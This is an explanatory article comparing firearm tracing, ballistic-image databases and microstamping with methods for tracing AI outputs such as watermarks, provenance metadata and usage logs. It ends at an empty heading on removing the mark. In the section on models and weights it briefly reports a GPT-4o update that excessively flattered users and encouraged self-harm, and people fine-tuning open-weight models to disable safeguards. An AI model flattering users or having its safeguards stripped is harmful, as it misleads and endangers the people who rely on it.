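# Tracing Harmful AI Outputs to Their Source, and What Firearm Tracing Mandates Show

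## What does it take to trace a gun or an AI output?

Firearm tracing follows a gun's recorded history from its maker, through the trade, to the first person who bought it from a shop. In the United States, one federal agency, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), traces guns for police at home and abroad. ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025* reports that it received 654,879 trace requests that year. Police need the gun itself because the trace relies on its serial number. If a shooter leaves behind only cartridge cases, the metal shells that held the powder and bullet, police have no serial number to look up. Several states have tried to solve this problem by making cases traceable to the gun.

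Tracing AI outputs is a newer idea, but it is similar to tracing guns. Somebody has a forged photograph, a fraudulent email or a piece of malicious code, suspects that an AI system produced it, and wants to know which system did and who requested it. In both fields, a trace is a chain of evidence from the harmful event to the tool, and then from the tool to a person. Either part can fail even if the other succeeds; police may have the right pistol, for example, and never learn who fired it.

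### What a pistol leaves on a cartridge case

A cartridge is a case holding a bullet, propellant and a primer, which is a small cap of explosive that goes off when struck. When someone pulls the trigger of a semiautomatic pistol, a steel rod called the firing pin springs forward and dents the primer. The primer explodes and lights the propellant, and the expanding gas drives the bullet down the barrel. The gas also pushes the case back against the breech face, the steel surface behind the cartridge, and drives the pistol's slide to the rear. As the slide moves, a small arm called the extractor pulls the case along by its rim until it hits a stub called the ejector and flips out of the gun. *Firearms and Toolmarks*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, lists the marks left on the metal: a small round dent near the centre, an impression of the breech face around it, a grip mark on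 the side and a nick where the ejector struck.

Revolvers go through the same firing sequence but keep their cases in the cylinder until the shooter empties it, so schemes that depend on finding a case work mostly for pistols. This limit matters less because pistols made up 74% of the crime guns that US police submitted for tracing in 2022 and 2023, and revolvers 7%, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*.

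Nobody designs the marks just described. They are incidental. Filing and milling leave fine ridges on the breech face and on the tip of the firing pin, and the softer metal of the primer takes their impression. Examiners who match cases to guns rely on the theory that cutting tools wear as they work, so that no two parts come out quite alike. The theory has awkward cases. The National Academies' *Firearms and Ammunition*, part of a 2008 review by the body that advises the US government on science, describes two 9mm pistols from the maker Lorcin, bought at the same time. Their breech faces left marks so similar that an examiner going by those marks alone could have matched a case to either gun. Lorcin had stamped the breech faces and not ground them afterwards. (Other marks on the cases did tell the two pistols apart.)

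A single gun does not always leave identical marks either. The firing pin can wobble and strike at a slightly different angle, and residue builds up on the steel. Changing the ammunition can alter the marks so much that an examiner cannot match two test shots from the same pistol.

A planted mark is one that somebody adds so that others can read it later, such as the serial number on a gun's frame. A more ambitious example is the microstamp, a microscopic code on the firing pin, which the pin presses into the cartridge case at each shot. Planted and incidental marks differ mostly in what the investigator must already have. Incidental scratches contain no code, so they are useful only when compared with those on a second cartridge case from the same gun. This is why Maryland and New York built databases of images of cartridge cases test-fired from new handguns. A planted code needs no second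 cartridge case, but it must be legible, and somebody must have kept a record of what it stands for.

AI outputs have both sorts of mark. A model may use certain phrasings more often or leave faint regularities in its images without anyone intending it, and a developer may also add a signal on purpose.

### From a serial number to a first buyer

An ordinary gun trace depends on the Gun Control Act of 1968, which requires makers and importers to put a serial number on each gun and every licensed gun business to record each gun it takes in or passes on. ATF's *National Tracing Center* (2023) describes how a trace works. Police recover a gun in a criminal investigation and send its maker, model, calibre and serial number to the tracing center. Police initially misidentify about 30% of the guns, so staff first check the description against reference tables and can correct most of the errors.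 They then search ATF's existing records, which include earlier traces, theft reports, the records of closed dealers, and reports of people who bought two or more handguns within five business days.

If none of that produces a match, the staff ask the maker or importer which wholesaler received the gun, ask the wholesaler which dealer received it, and ask the dealer for Form 4473, which identifies the buyer. Each business has 24 hours to answer.

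The procedure is roundabout by design. Since 2012, Congress has permanently barred ATF from spending money to consolidate dealers' sales records, so most of the information stays with the businesses until ATF asks for it. But dealers who close down must send their files to ATF within 30 days. ATF received 65 million pages of these files in 2021, had a backlog of 47 million, and used such records to complete 46% of the requests it received in 2022 and 2023.

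A gun trace can be fast when everything works. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, ATF traced the gun left at the scene to a buyer unknown to investigators. Investigators arrested him within hours, according to an ATF (2026) fact sheet defending the tracing center's record.

In 1999, ATF completed 82,669 of 156,359 traces, or 52.9%, excluding foreign requests, according to figures reproduced in the National Academies' *Feasibility of a National Reference Ballistic Image Database*. For guns recovered in the United States between 2017 and 2021, ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) reports that 1,482,861 of 1,922,577 were traced to a buyer, or 77%. Both publications break down the failures, in categories that don't match exactly but still allow a useful comparison.

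| Why the trace failed (share of all requests) | 1999 | 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or incomplete request | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Problem with the serial number | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| Gun too old | 10.4% | 3.4% |
| Dealer's record missing or faulty | 9.7% | 5.0% |
| Gun traced to a police, military or other government body | not listed | 1.3% |
| Other | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| All failures | 47.1% | 22.9% |

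Since then the rate has levelled off. For guns recovered in 2023, ATF identified a buyer in 411,207 of 515,121 cases (79.8%). Some of the long improvement came from ATF training police to fill in requests properly. The passage of time also helped, because guns from before the 1968 law, which can't be traced, fell from 11.6% of requests in 2000 to 3.2% in 2021.

The 79.8% figure is closest to what most people would mean by a successful trace, though it is easy to confuse with other percentages. ATF also reports that it "completed" 84% of traces in 2021, but it counts a trace as complete once the maker or importer is confirmed, which may be several steps short of a buyer. According to the 2026 fact sheet, roughly 75% of requests, including those from abroad, produce a lead that police can use.

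Even a successful trace ends at the first retail buyer (or the last recorded one, if the gun later passed through a dealer again), who is often not the person who fired the gun. Tracing also requires that the gun went through the licensed trade. Privately made firearms, which people assemble from kits or parts, may have no serial number. Police submitted 1,629 suspected ones for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, though part of that rise reflects officers learning to recognise them.

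### Models, weights and who runs them

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

Here s_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over all the tokens, and T, the "temperature", is a setting that makes lower-scoring tokens more or less likely to be chosen. Suppose the text so far is "The suspect fled in a" and only three continuations are possible: "car" with a score of 3, "van" with 2 and "taxi" with 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The software draws one token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. At many points several tokens would do nearly as well, which makes it possible to hide a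 signal in the choices without spoiling the prose.

Many image models work by diffusion. The software starts with a grid of random noise. The model uses the user's description to estimate which part of the grid is noise, and the software removes a little of that noise. After enough rounds, a picture is left. Other image models generate a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence.

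In all these systems, the behaviour comes from the weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training has adjusted. The weights are stored as a large file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model, so tracing depends heavily on who has it.

Users of a hosted model don't have access to its weights. They send requests to servers that the provider or another company controls, and receive answers. The company can ask users to create an account, keep records, block requests and change the model afterwards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update in April 2025 and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

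Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. OpenAI has also released one of these, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The company cannot reliably recall those copies, and it cannot see how most of them are used. Users can switch off any filter that comes with the model, and they can change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. People have already fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A model may also pass between many people in several countries, each of whom changes something before sharing it again, which makes it harder to say who is accountable for the result.

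Tracing an AI output depends a little more on where the model runs than on who released it. If a company hosts an open-weight model on its own servers, records may exist just as they would for a closed model. Outputs are difficult to trace when someone runs a private copy on their own machine.

The comparison with guns is weakest here. Pistols from the same production line have different scratches, and the law requires each to have its own serial number, but downloaded copies of the same weights file are identical. Unless someone deliberately adds a difference or a user changes the weights, an examiner can't tell from the outputs which copy produced them.

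### Four questions, and how often the answers are wrong

Tracing a suspicious image or text involves at least four questions: whether AI made it, which model was used, which copy of that model or customer account it came from, and which person was responsible. A method that answers one of these may not help with the next. The same is true of guns. Glock pistols have an unusual rectangular firing pin, so a rectangular dent in a cartridge case points to the make of gun but doesn't show which Glock fired it. The serial number identifies the individual gun, and the dealer's form gives investigators a first person to ask about.

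Most proposals for tracing AI outputs rely on a watermark, provenance metadata or a usage log. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in generated text, images or sound that a detector with the right key can find. Provenance metadata is a record of how a file was made and with what tool, attached to the file and usually digitally signed. A usage log is a provider's record of accounts, prompts, outputs and times. A watermark that is the same for all users can at best indicate the model. A log can identify the account, but only if the request went through a company that kept one.

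A watermark detector gives each item a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it flags the item as watermarked. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items it flags, and the detection rate is the share of marked items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without its false-positive rate. For this reason, researchers often report detection "at 1% false positives".

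If a newspaper checks 10,000 photographs, of which 1,000 carry a watermark, with a detector that finds 90% of marked pictures and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones, it will flag 900 marked pictures and 90 unmarked ones. About 91% of its flags will be right. If only 10 of the 10,000 carry the watermark, the same detector at the same setting will flag 9 of them and about 100 unmarked pictures, so more than 90% of its flags will be wrong. An investigator searching a large collection for a rare item therefore needs a false-positive rate far below 1%, and will usually have to accept missing more of the marked items to get it.

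## Why did databases of test-fired cartridge cases yield so few leads?

Maryland in 2000 and New York in 2001 each set up a reference database, a collection of images of cartridge cases test-fired from all new handguns sold in the state. Police could search it with a case found at a shooting to look for the one gun that had fired it.

In 1935 the firearms expert Julian Hatcher wrote that some well-intentioned people had nearly secured a federal law requiring makers to fire a bullet from every handgun and keep it on file. In a passage reproduced by the National Academies, he objected that nobody had a way to sort the fine scratches into groups, so one examiner would need four or five years to search a single year's output of 1,000 guns from one maker. Computers later made the sorting feasible, but the states' experience showed that a database needed much more than that to produce leads.

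### The state databases and the national network

Maryland required dealers to supply a fired case from every handgun they sold, and the state police crime laboratory kept the cases and their images. New York required manufacturers to pack a fired case in a sealed container with each pistol or revolver, and the container went to the state police when the gun was sold. According to the National Academies' *Ballistic Imaging*, both states left out bullets because a maker would have had to fire into a water tank, one shot at a time, and retrieve each bullet.

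Neither scheme directly identified a shooter. New York separated the buyer's details from the sample and sent the details to another agency, so its image database held no names. A match told police which gun it was and where it was sold, but they still had to consult the seller's records to find the first buyer.

Both states used a commercial system, the Integrated Ballistics Identification System (IBIS). An operator photographs the marks on a case through a microscope. The software reduces each image to a mathematical signature, scores its similarity to those on file and ranks the results. Only a firearms examiner can declare a match, after looking through the top results on a screen, sending for the physical cases that seem promising and comparing them under a microscope.

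ATF already ran a national network on the same equipment, the National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN). ATF set it up in 1997, and by 2005 it linked 230 law enforcement agencies. But NIBIN holds only evidence from crime scenes and test shots from guns that police have connected with crimes. ATF's *National Integrated Ballistic Information Network (NIBIN)* (2023) confirms that the network stores nothing from a gun's manufacture, import or sale. The law also barred Maryland and New York from linking their databases directly to NIBIN.

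Police use NIBIN to find out whether the same gun was fired at more than one shooting, which doesn't require knowing who bought it. Every entry comes from a criminal investigation, so any two might be connected, and the software automatically compares each new entry with the others. In a reference database, most entries come from guns that will never be used in a crime, and there is no reason to expect two new guns to match each other. ATF counted more than 217,000 leads from 378 NIBIN sites in the 2024 fiscal year. In 2008, the National Academies described hits from the two state databases as scarce, although one hit in Maryland had led to a conviction.

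Interest in a national reference database grew after the sniper shootings around Washington in October 2002. Members of Congress introduced several bills, which stalled in the wider dispute over gun control. Supporters thought a database was essential to reducing gun violence, while opponents saw it as a first step towards a national gun registry. In 2004 the Justice Department asked the National Academies to study the idea. A committee of their National Research Council concluded in its March 2008 report, *Ballistic Imaging* (Cork, Rolph and colleagues, eds., 2008), that a national database of all new and imported guns was "not advisable at this time". The committee was told to judge the options on scientific evidence and not to rule any in or out on cost alone.

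A National Rifle Association spokesman told The Washington Times (2008) that the group liked what it had seen so far. The response from firearms examiners is more informative, because they disagreed with the committee about much else. In *The Response of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners*, Murdock, Smith and colleagues (2008) objected to the committee's finding that nobody had fully demonstrated that a gun's marks are unique and reproducible, and complained that it had no practising examiner among its members. But they had "no quarrel" with its advice on the national database.

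### Six stages to a match

The National Academies committee broke the chance of a true match into six probabilities and multiplied them. In order of events, and with the bar meaning "given that", its formula is:

P(true match) = P(collected) × P(submitted | collected) × P(entered | submitted) × P(in top K | entered) × P(noticed | in top K) × P(confirmed | noticed)

For the database to produce a lead, somebody must first collect a usable sample case from the new gun and submit it, and staff must enter it instead of leaving it in a backlog. When police search with a case from a crime, the software must rank the right entry among the results an examiner is prepared to look through. The examiner must then notice the resemblance on the screen and confirm it by comparing the two physical cases.

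A search also needs the cartridge case from the crime scene. Police have to find it undamaged and decide to run the search, so a lead depends on more steps than the formula includes.

Because the six terms multiply, the whole system can be mediocre even if every stage is decent. If each stage works 90% of the time, the system works about 53% of the time. If five stages work 90% of the time and the sixth only 10%, the system works about 6% of the time, and perfecting the other five would raise that only to 10%. Only one of the six terms describes the software, and the committee pointed out that the system could still fail even if the software ranked the right case in the top K every time.

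Many searches failed because the databases had no sample from the gun used. The committee considered the most important limit to be the huge stock of unsampled guns already in circulation. At the time, Americans were buying about 4.5 million new guns a year, including about 2 million handguns, and roughly another 2 million second-hand guns. A state database held samples only from handguns sold new in that state after its law took effect. If those made up a fifth of the pistols fired at crime scenes (a hypothetical figure), four in five searches would fail even if everything else worked perfectly.

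### How good does the ranking have to be?

Suppose the right gun is on file along with N others. Let p be the chance that a wrong case scores higher than the right one. If the comparisons are independent, the number of wrong cases ahead of the right one behaves like the number of tails in N tosses of a coin that lands tails with probability p. The average is N × p. The right case reaches the top ten if no more than nine wrong ones beat it:

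P(top ten) = Σ (i = 0 to 9) [N! / (i! (N − i)!)] × p^i × (1 − p)^(N − i)

When N is large, the answer depends almost entirely on the average, N × p. These are the results for a database of 100,000 guns:

| Chance that a given wrong case wins (p) | Average number of wrong cases ahead | Chance that the right case is in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00004 | 4 | 99% |
| 0.000062 | 6.2 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 46% |
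| 0.002 | 200 | practically nil |

The last row uses the best overall value measured for the committee. It comes from a NIST experiment that Vorburger, Yen and colleagues (2007) describe in *Surface Topography Analysis for a Feasibility Assessment of a National Ballistics Imaging Database*. Over three days, they fired three brands of ammunition through 12 new 9mm pistols, four each from Sig Sauer, Ruger and Smith & Wesson. This gave them 108 cases, nine from each gun. They then measured the height of the metal surface in three dimensions, instead of photographing it as IBIS did, and compared every case with every other.

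On that small collection, the top-ten list from the breech-face marks contained an average of 7.94 of each case's eight true partners, compared with 5.57 for IBIS. But each case had only 99 wrong candidates, so a p of 0.002 put about 0.2 wrong cases ahead of a right one. With 100,000 candidates, the same p would put 200 ahead. For the IBIS photographs of the same marks, p averaged about 0.08 across the 12 guns, which would put 8,000 ahead.

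The figure of 200 is an average across guns that differed widely. When Vorburger and colleagues calculated p separately for each of the 12 pistols, about half were distinctive enough for a database of 100,000, while a few poor performers raised the pooled figure. Many matching cartridge cases would therefore rank near the top of the list and others far down it, and police could not tell beforehand which kind they had. The experiment was also too small to measure a probability of six in 100,000 with any confidence.

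The study may also have overstated how well the technology works, because the pistols were new and came from three established makers. The researchers couldn't buy new examples of some cheap models common in crime. They also tried their method on 70 cartridge cases from ten Sig Sauer pistols that California had used in an earlier test. About a quarter of the time, breech-face marks from a different gun scored as a closer match than marks from the same gun. For three of the ten guns, matching by firing-pin marks did worse than chance.

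A longer list of results would make an examiner less likely to miss the right case, but the list would have to grow almost in proportion to the database. The National Academies committee calculated the length needed, using a model in which right and wrong scores each follow a bell curve. If the right scores average four standard deviations above the wrong ones and both vary equally, p is about 0.0023, close to NIST's best. To be 99% sure of including the right case, an examiner would then need the top 325 results from 10,000 similar guns, and roughly the top 3,255 from 100,000.

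The committee also tried a much more favorable assumption, that the score for a correct match never varies. In that case, the top eight results would be enough for 100,000 guns. But Vorburger and colleagues found that scores for correct matches usually varied more than scores for incorrect ones, which suggests that even the list of 3,255 is too short.

### Ammunition, mixed-up samples and too few searches

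California tested the idea on real guns before deciding whether to build its own database. Kopel and Burnett (2003), who opposed such databases, describe the design in a paper also called *Ballistic Imaging*. The researchers filed one case from each of 792 Smith & Wesson pistols of the same model, then searched with 50 more cases from those guns, all of the same brand of ammunition. IBIS put the right gun in its top 15 only 62% of the time. When they searched with 72 cases of five other brands, fired from 22 pistols, the rate fell to 38%. A database this small should make matching easier, though including only one model made it harder than usual.

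Criminals have no reason to use the brand of ammunition that the manufacturer chose for its test shot. Opponents of reference databases often argued that a gun owner could defeat them by changing the firing pin or altering the marks. The committee thought "defeat" was perhaps too strong a word. It gave more weight to ammunition, because a shooter could unintentionally spoil a search by using a different brand.

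Better imaging might have reduced this problem. In the NIST experiment, the average three-dimensional similarity score for breech-face marks from the same gun fell only from 64 to 61 when the ammunition brands differed. The IBIS score, which is on a different scale, fell from 75 to 50. Manufacturers could also have filed samples from several brands, but that would have cost them more and enlarged the database.

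Some sample cases came from the wrong gun. When the police in Scottsdale, Arizona, bought a large batch of new Glocks, examiners took 15 of the pistols and compared the two sample cases packed with each one to cases officers had just fired from it. Both samples matched for two pistols, and one matched for another two. Neither sample matched for the remaining 11, and in six of those packages the two samples appeared to come from two different guns.

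Maryland had the same problem. Its staff searched the database for a crime gun they knew had been sold in the state and found no good match. When police later recovered the gun, the case on file had come from a different gun, as far as examiners could tell. Maryland's police reported in 2003 that Glock had since taken steps to correct the fault. A faulty sample is arguably worse than a missing one, because the records show the gun as on file. Preventing such mix-ups takes work on the production line. Beretta's staff estimated the cost of Maryland's test firing at about $7 a gun.

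Both states also collected samples from revolvers, which rarely leave cases behind, so even a perfect record of a revolver's marks would seldom have helped. US makers produced 294,099 revolvers in 2004, or 29% of their handguns. In its review of the first three years, the Maryland State Police found that the gun most often traced in the state was a Smith & Wesson .38 revolver.

Police also rarely searched the databases. Because the law kept the state databases separate from NIBIN, officers had to take their evidence to a particular site with its own equipment. This was inconvenient, and handing over physical evidence raised concerns about the chain of custody. Police in New York ran far fewer searches than expected. The National Academies committee called the lack of searches a major reason for the lack of hits, and quoted a critic of Maryland's database who had made the same point: "If you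 don't use the system . . . it isn't going to work".

Few people searched the databases, and a rarely searched database will produce few leads however good its software is. The scarcity of hits by 2008 is therefore weaker evidence against the matching technology than it first appears. The California and NIST experiments provide stronger evidence because researchers ran the searches and knew the right answers. More searches in Maryland and New York would probably have produced more hits, along with many long lists of similar cartridge cases for examiners to work through.

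### Were there simply too many guns?

The committee found a logical flaw in a simpler argument that critics often made, that millions of new guns would overwhelm any computer. It estimated that 84 operators could enter a million guns a year at ten minutes per gun, and that the images would take up about a terabyte. A search would compare a crime-scene case only with the entries left after filtering by calibre, firing-pin shape, dates and perhaps region, which in the committee's example were a twentieth of the collection. On that basis, about 20 ordinary computers could run 1,000 searches a day against one year's guns, although each additional year of guns would require more computers.

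The committee also rejected the argument because it would count against every large collection of ballistic images, including NIBIN. NIBIN held roughly 860,000 images when Vorburger and colleagues wrote, and the committee considered it a valuable service worth improving.

In the bell-curve model, the number of results an examiner must check depends mostly on how many similar guns are on file, rather than on the total. With 10,000 similar guns, the examiner had to check the top 325 results to be 99% sure of including the right one. When the committee added a million guns with very different marks, the number stayed at 325, because such guns almost never outscore the right one.

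Similar guns cause the trouble, and a reference database collects many of them because it takes in every new pistol of a popular model, often made with the same tools. The number of guns does matter here. With 10,000 similar guns, a p of 0.002 would still put about 20 wrong cartridge cases ahead of the right one, which is too many for a top-ten list but perhaps manageable for a patient examiner. With the 0.08 that IBIS averaged in the NIST experiment, there would be about 800. The smaller state databases were therefore more reasonable than a national one, but the equipment of the time was still far from good enough.

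The committee nevertheless wanted Maryland and New York to keep their databases, mainly for research. Each entry in a reference database should come from a different gun, so any two entries are a known non-match. Researchers can use thousands of such pairs to measure how similar the marks of different guns can be and improve the scoring. Examiners can learn from them too. In 1997, during ATF's early work with IBIS, Joseph Masson noticed that as the collection of 9mm cases grew, cases from different guns began to appear near the top of the list. Some were hard to tell apart even under a comparison microscope. Masson suggested that examiners study these near misses to sharpen their judgement.

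The committee also recommended that the states make searching easier for their own police forces and evaluate the results. It wanted researchers to compare the state images with NIBIN's where the law allowed. It named microstamping as an alternative that needed in-depth study.

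## Does microstamping leave a readable mark, and can it be removed?

Microstamping would save police from searching through thousands of similar cartridge cases, as long as the code is legible and nobody has removed the engraved part from the gun.

### The engraved firing pin

Todd Lizotte and Orest Ohar, two mechanical engineers, developed microstamping in the 1990s. They had been engraving logos on firing pins so that makers could brand the spent cases, and realised that the technique could also help police, according to The Smoking Gun's *Why Does the Gun Industry Oppose Microstamping*, a page from the gun-control group Everytown. An ultraviolet laser cuts the mark into the tip of the pin, which is typically about 1.9 mm across. The characters are too small for the naked eye but visible under an ordinary microscope at about 20 times magnification.

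A firing pin has very little room for engraving. California's first microstamping law called for the gun's make, model and serial number, which would not fit at a legible size. *What Micro Serialized Firing Pins Can Add to Firearm Identification* (Howitt, Tulleners and Beddow, 2008), a paper from the University of California, Davis, describes the compromise. Lizotte's company engraved an eight-character code in two rows of four, and a database would link each code to a gun. If each character can be any letter or digit, there are about 2.8 trillion possible codes.

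A "gear code", a ring of teeth and gaps cut into the edge of the tip, surrounds the characters. It holds the same information as a backup for cartridge cases where some of the characters are unreadable. Earlier pins also had a ring of dots or a bar code along the side.

The primer takes the whole impression in a fraction of a second, and the pin can spoil it by striking twice or by dragging across the primer as the case starts to move. Gas pressure can also push the primer metal back around the tip and distort the dent. Howitt and colleagues found that how often these things happened depended largely on the gun's design, but also on the brand of ammunition, since some primers are harder than others.

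### What the tests found

George Krivosta, an examiner at the Suffolk County Crime Laboratory in New York, published an early outside test in 2006, *NanoTag Markings From Another Perspective*. Krivosta used first-generation pins, which had characters but no backup code, and could read all eight characters on 54 of 100 cartridge cases.

The UC Davis study covered more guns. For the durability test, Howitt and colleagues put engraved pins in six new Smith & Wesson pistols issued to California Highway Patrol cadets, who each fired about 2,500 rounds in training. Afterwards, the letters and numbers on all six pins were somewhat flattened but still legible. The dots had become illegible, and the bar codes had worn down from rubbing against the hole that the pin passes through. This is good evidence that the letters and numbers last, at least in one sturdy model firing one brand of ammunition.

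To test legibility, the researchers fired a range of ammunition brands from five other pistols, two rifles and a shotgun, and examined every cartridge case under the sort of microscope crime laboratories already own. They counted a character only if all of it was legible. In the centrefire pistols, whose cartridges have a primer in the middle of the base, an average of 76% to 95% of the characters transferred, depending on the pistol. In the one rimfire pistol, a .22 Ruger, the average was 16%. A rimfire cartridge has no separate primer, so the pin has to mark the brass rim of the case. When the researchers retested a brand several hundred rounds later, the result was much the same, so the differences between brands were not just chance.

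The researchers could say little about the backup codes. The gear code looked clear on many cartridge cases, but they never obtained the key to it, so they could not check whether anyone could decode it.

The best results come from Chumbley, Kreiser and colleagues (2012), in *Clarity of Microstamped Identifiers as a Function of Primer Hardness*. They put a six-character code and a gear code on the firing pins of three 9mm pistols, a Sig Sauer, a Taurus and a Hi-Point, and fired 100 rounds of each of ten brands through each gun. Excluding one brand with a lacquer coating, all six characters were readable on 98.1% of the cases from the best pistol, 94.2% from the next and 73.7% from the Hi-Point. Even if every lacquered case had been unreadable, the overall rate would have been about 88% for the best pistol and about 66% for the Hi-Point.

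The gear code showed up consistently on cases from the Hi-Point, which was the worst gun for characters, but transferred very poorly or not at all from the Taurus. This is a reasonable argument for having both kinds of mark, although the researchers recorded only whether any of the gear code was visible, not how much.

In a follow-up study, *Gear Code Extraction from Microstamped Cartridges*, Grieve, Chumbley and colleagues (2013) re-examined 26 of the worst cartridge cases with a scanning electron microscope. They could read more of the characters and gear code, but still could not recover everything on every case. Police may not be able to use this method. Howitt and colleagues point out that most crime laboratories use their electron microscopes to look for gunshot residue on suspects' hands, and a fired cartridge case would contaminate the instrument.

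Lizotte and Ohar, who invented microstamping, co-wrote both papers. Their co-authors included researchers at Iowa State University, and the results are not suspiciously uniform, but nobody has repeated the work without the inventors.

New Jersey ran a much smaller test in August 2023. Lizotte's company, TACLABS, was the only one to respond when the state asked for prototypes. It supplied a Colt .45 that Lizotte said had already fired more than 1,800 rounds. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General's *Microstamping Viability Report* (2024), an armorer fired three kinds of ammunition until staff had collected 50 cases. Several others landed behind the range's soundproofing, where staff couldn't reach them. An examiner then chose ten of the collected cases, including the first, the last and three from a burst of rapid fire.

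Only the first of the ten cases had all eight characters. Three had seven, one had six, one had five and four had four. The gear code appeared complete on eight cases, including three of the four with only four characters. But the examiner knew the expected code in advance, which makes a faint character easier to recognise. The gear-code scores were also estimates by eye, checked by a second examiner, because Lizotte's software for decoding the ring was not available at the test site.

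| Test | Guns | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krivosta, 2006 | First-generation pins | Cases with all eight characters | 54% |
| Howitt and colleagues, 2008 | Centrefire pistols | Average share of characters per case | 76% to 95%, by pistol |
| Howitt and colleagues, 2008 | One rimfire pistol | Average share of characters per case | 16% |
| Chumbley and colleagues, 2012 | Three 9mm pistols, nine brands | Cases with all six characters | 98.1%, 94.2% and 73.7% |
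| New Jersey, 2023 | One .45 pistol | Cases with all eight characters | 1 of 10 |
| New Jersey, 2023 | The same ten cases | Average share of characters per case | 70% |

### How much of the code does an investigator need?

Some percentages in the table give the share of characters that transferred, while others give the share of cartridge cases with a complete set, which explains some of the disagreement over them. If each character has a 90% chance of transferring, independently of the others, all eight will transfer only 43% of the time. On the same assumption, Krivosta's 54% for complete sets corresponds to an average of about 93% per character, so it may not be much worse than the UC Davis results for centrefire pistols. In New Jersey, 70% of the characters transferred across ten cases, but only one case had a complete set.

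Whether a partial code is useful depends on how the authorities assign codes. Suppose ten million guns have codes scattered at random among the 2.8 trillion possibilities. An examiner who can read only four of the eight characters will be left with the right gun and, on average, about six wrong ones. With five characters, the examiner will usually be left with only the right gun. But if a state issues codes in sequence, so that all the guns from one maker begin with the same four characters, an examiner who can't read the last four can't rule out any gun in the sequence.

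Scattered codes would also make misreading less dangerous. An examiner who mistook an 8 for a B would almost always get a code that matched no gun, and would know that something was wrong. If codes were sequential, the same mistake could lead to somebody else's pistol. The six Highway Patrol pins had sequential codes, SW10 1234 to SW10 1239, which was sensible for comparing wear but would be unwise in a real scheme.

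Investigators often have more than one cartridge case from a shooting and can combine the characters they read from each. Two of New Jersey's incomplete cases, one with six characters and the other with seven, together give the full code. But combining cases has limited benefit because the same characters tend to fail each time. The letter A was legible on all ten cases and the letter C on only three. The three cases from the rapid burst had four legible characters each, but together they supply only five of the eight. Three quick shots with one brand of ammunition may therefore leave the same characters illegible on every case.

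### Viable in New Jersey and California, disputed in Washington

New Jersey certified microstamping as viable in February 2024, meaning that a device exists that can regularly leave a mark police can readily link to a particular gun, "including after sustained firing". The state set no minimum share of characters or cartridge cases that must be readable. It treated the published studies as corroboration and gave the most weight to the study by Chumbley and colleagues because it was the most recent, but acknowledged that the inventors' involvement in that study "presents questions of bias".

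California reached the same conclusion on 18 July 2025, after a small test firing of its own. The state Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* reports that engraved firing pins can imprint a unique array of characters on spent cases. Before any requirement takes effect, the department must also determine whether anyone can buy such pins.

Both states asked, roughly, whether microstamping can work. In February 2026 Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, asked NIST a harder question, about the technology's "true capabilities and limitations". NIST replied on 12 August with a seven-page letter reviewing other people's work. It had never researched microstamping itself and ran no tests for the letter.

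Opponents of microstamping have publicised the letter most eagerly. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, quotes it at length in *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026). Two sites for gun enthusiasts also go through its contents, CAT Outdoors in *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* and Pew Pew Tactical in *Federal Review Finds Microstamping Technology Isn't Reliable*. Their headlines are stronger than the passages they quote. NIST wrote that "there is significant disagreement regarding the viability of this technology".

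NIST accepted that researchers had read codes after as many as 2,500 rounds, and noted that the two state investigations had come out in favour. But it also found that legibility varied with the gun, the shape of the firing pin and the ammunition, and that residue could fill the engraving and hide the code. Its most serious criticism is that nobody has done a large, independent, blind study, in which examiners read codes without knowing the answer. The existing studies used few observers and marks from a single manufacturer, and NIST says these limits "currently preclude reliable estimates for error rates under real-world conditions".

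That criticism is fair and applies to the states' evidence too, but it is compatible with what the states found. A well-made pin in a suitable centrefire pistol can leave a fully legible code on most cartridge cases, but nobody knows how often examiners would read the code correctly across the pistols and ammunition used in real shootings. Howitt and colleagues noted that California dealers sold more than 2,000 makes and models of semiautomatic handgun each year. Researchers have tested a handful, usually with one gun of each model, so a poor result could reflect either the model or that particular pistol.

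Both sides mostly cite the same few studies. Pew Pew Tactical reports a 90% failure rate in New Jersey's test because only one of the ten cartridge cases had a complete set of characters (it also mistakenly says the state fired ten handguns). New Jersey's officials stressed that all ten cases had some usable information. The accounts differ because of the gear code, which the critics ignore and the state could not decode on the spot. UC Davis's summary of its own study accurately reported that the characters and gear codes generally transferred well, and NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, accurately quotes the researchers' advice against a mandate. Those researchers, Howitt and colleagues, thought the letters and numbers promising but called a mandate "counter-indicated" until someone had tested about 3,000 engraved pins in a variety of handguns. When NIST reviewed the field 18 years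 later, it still had no such study to cite.

Cost estimates differ just as widely. Lizotte estimates $3 to $10 a gun in high-volume production, while industry representatives say retooling would add more than $200 to the price. The UC Davis researchers paid $250 a pin for their 14 prototypes, but calculated that a plant engraving pins for every handgun sold in California could engrave them for about $8 each in the first year and under $2 after that. Their calculation covers only the engraving. Nobody has worked out what a national database of codes would cost.

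### Removing the mark

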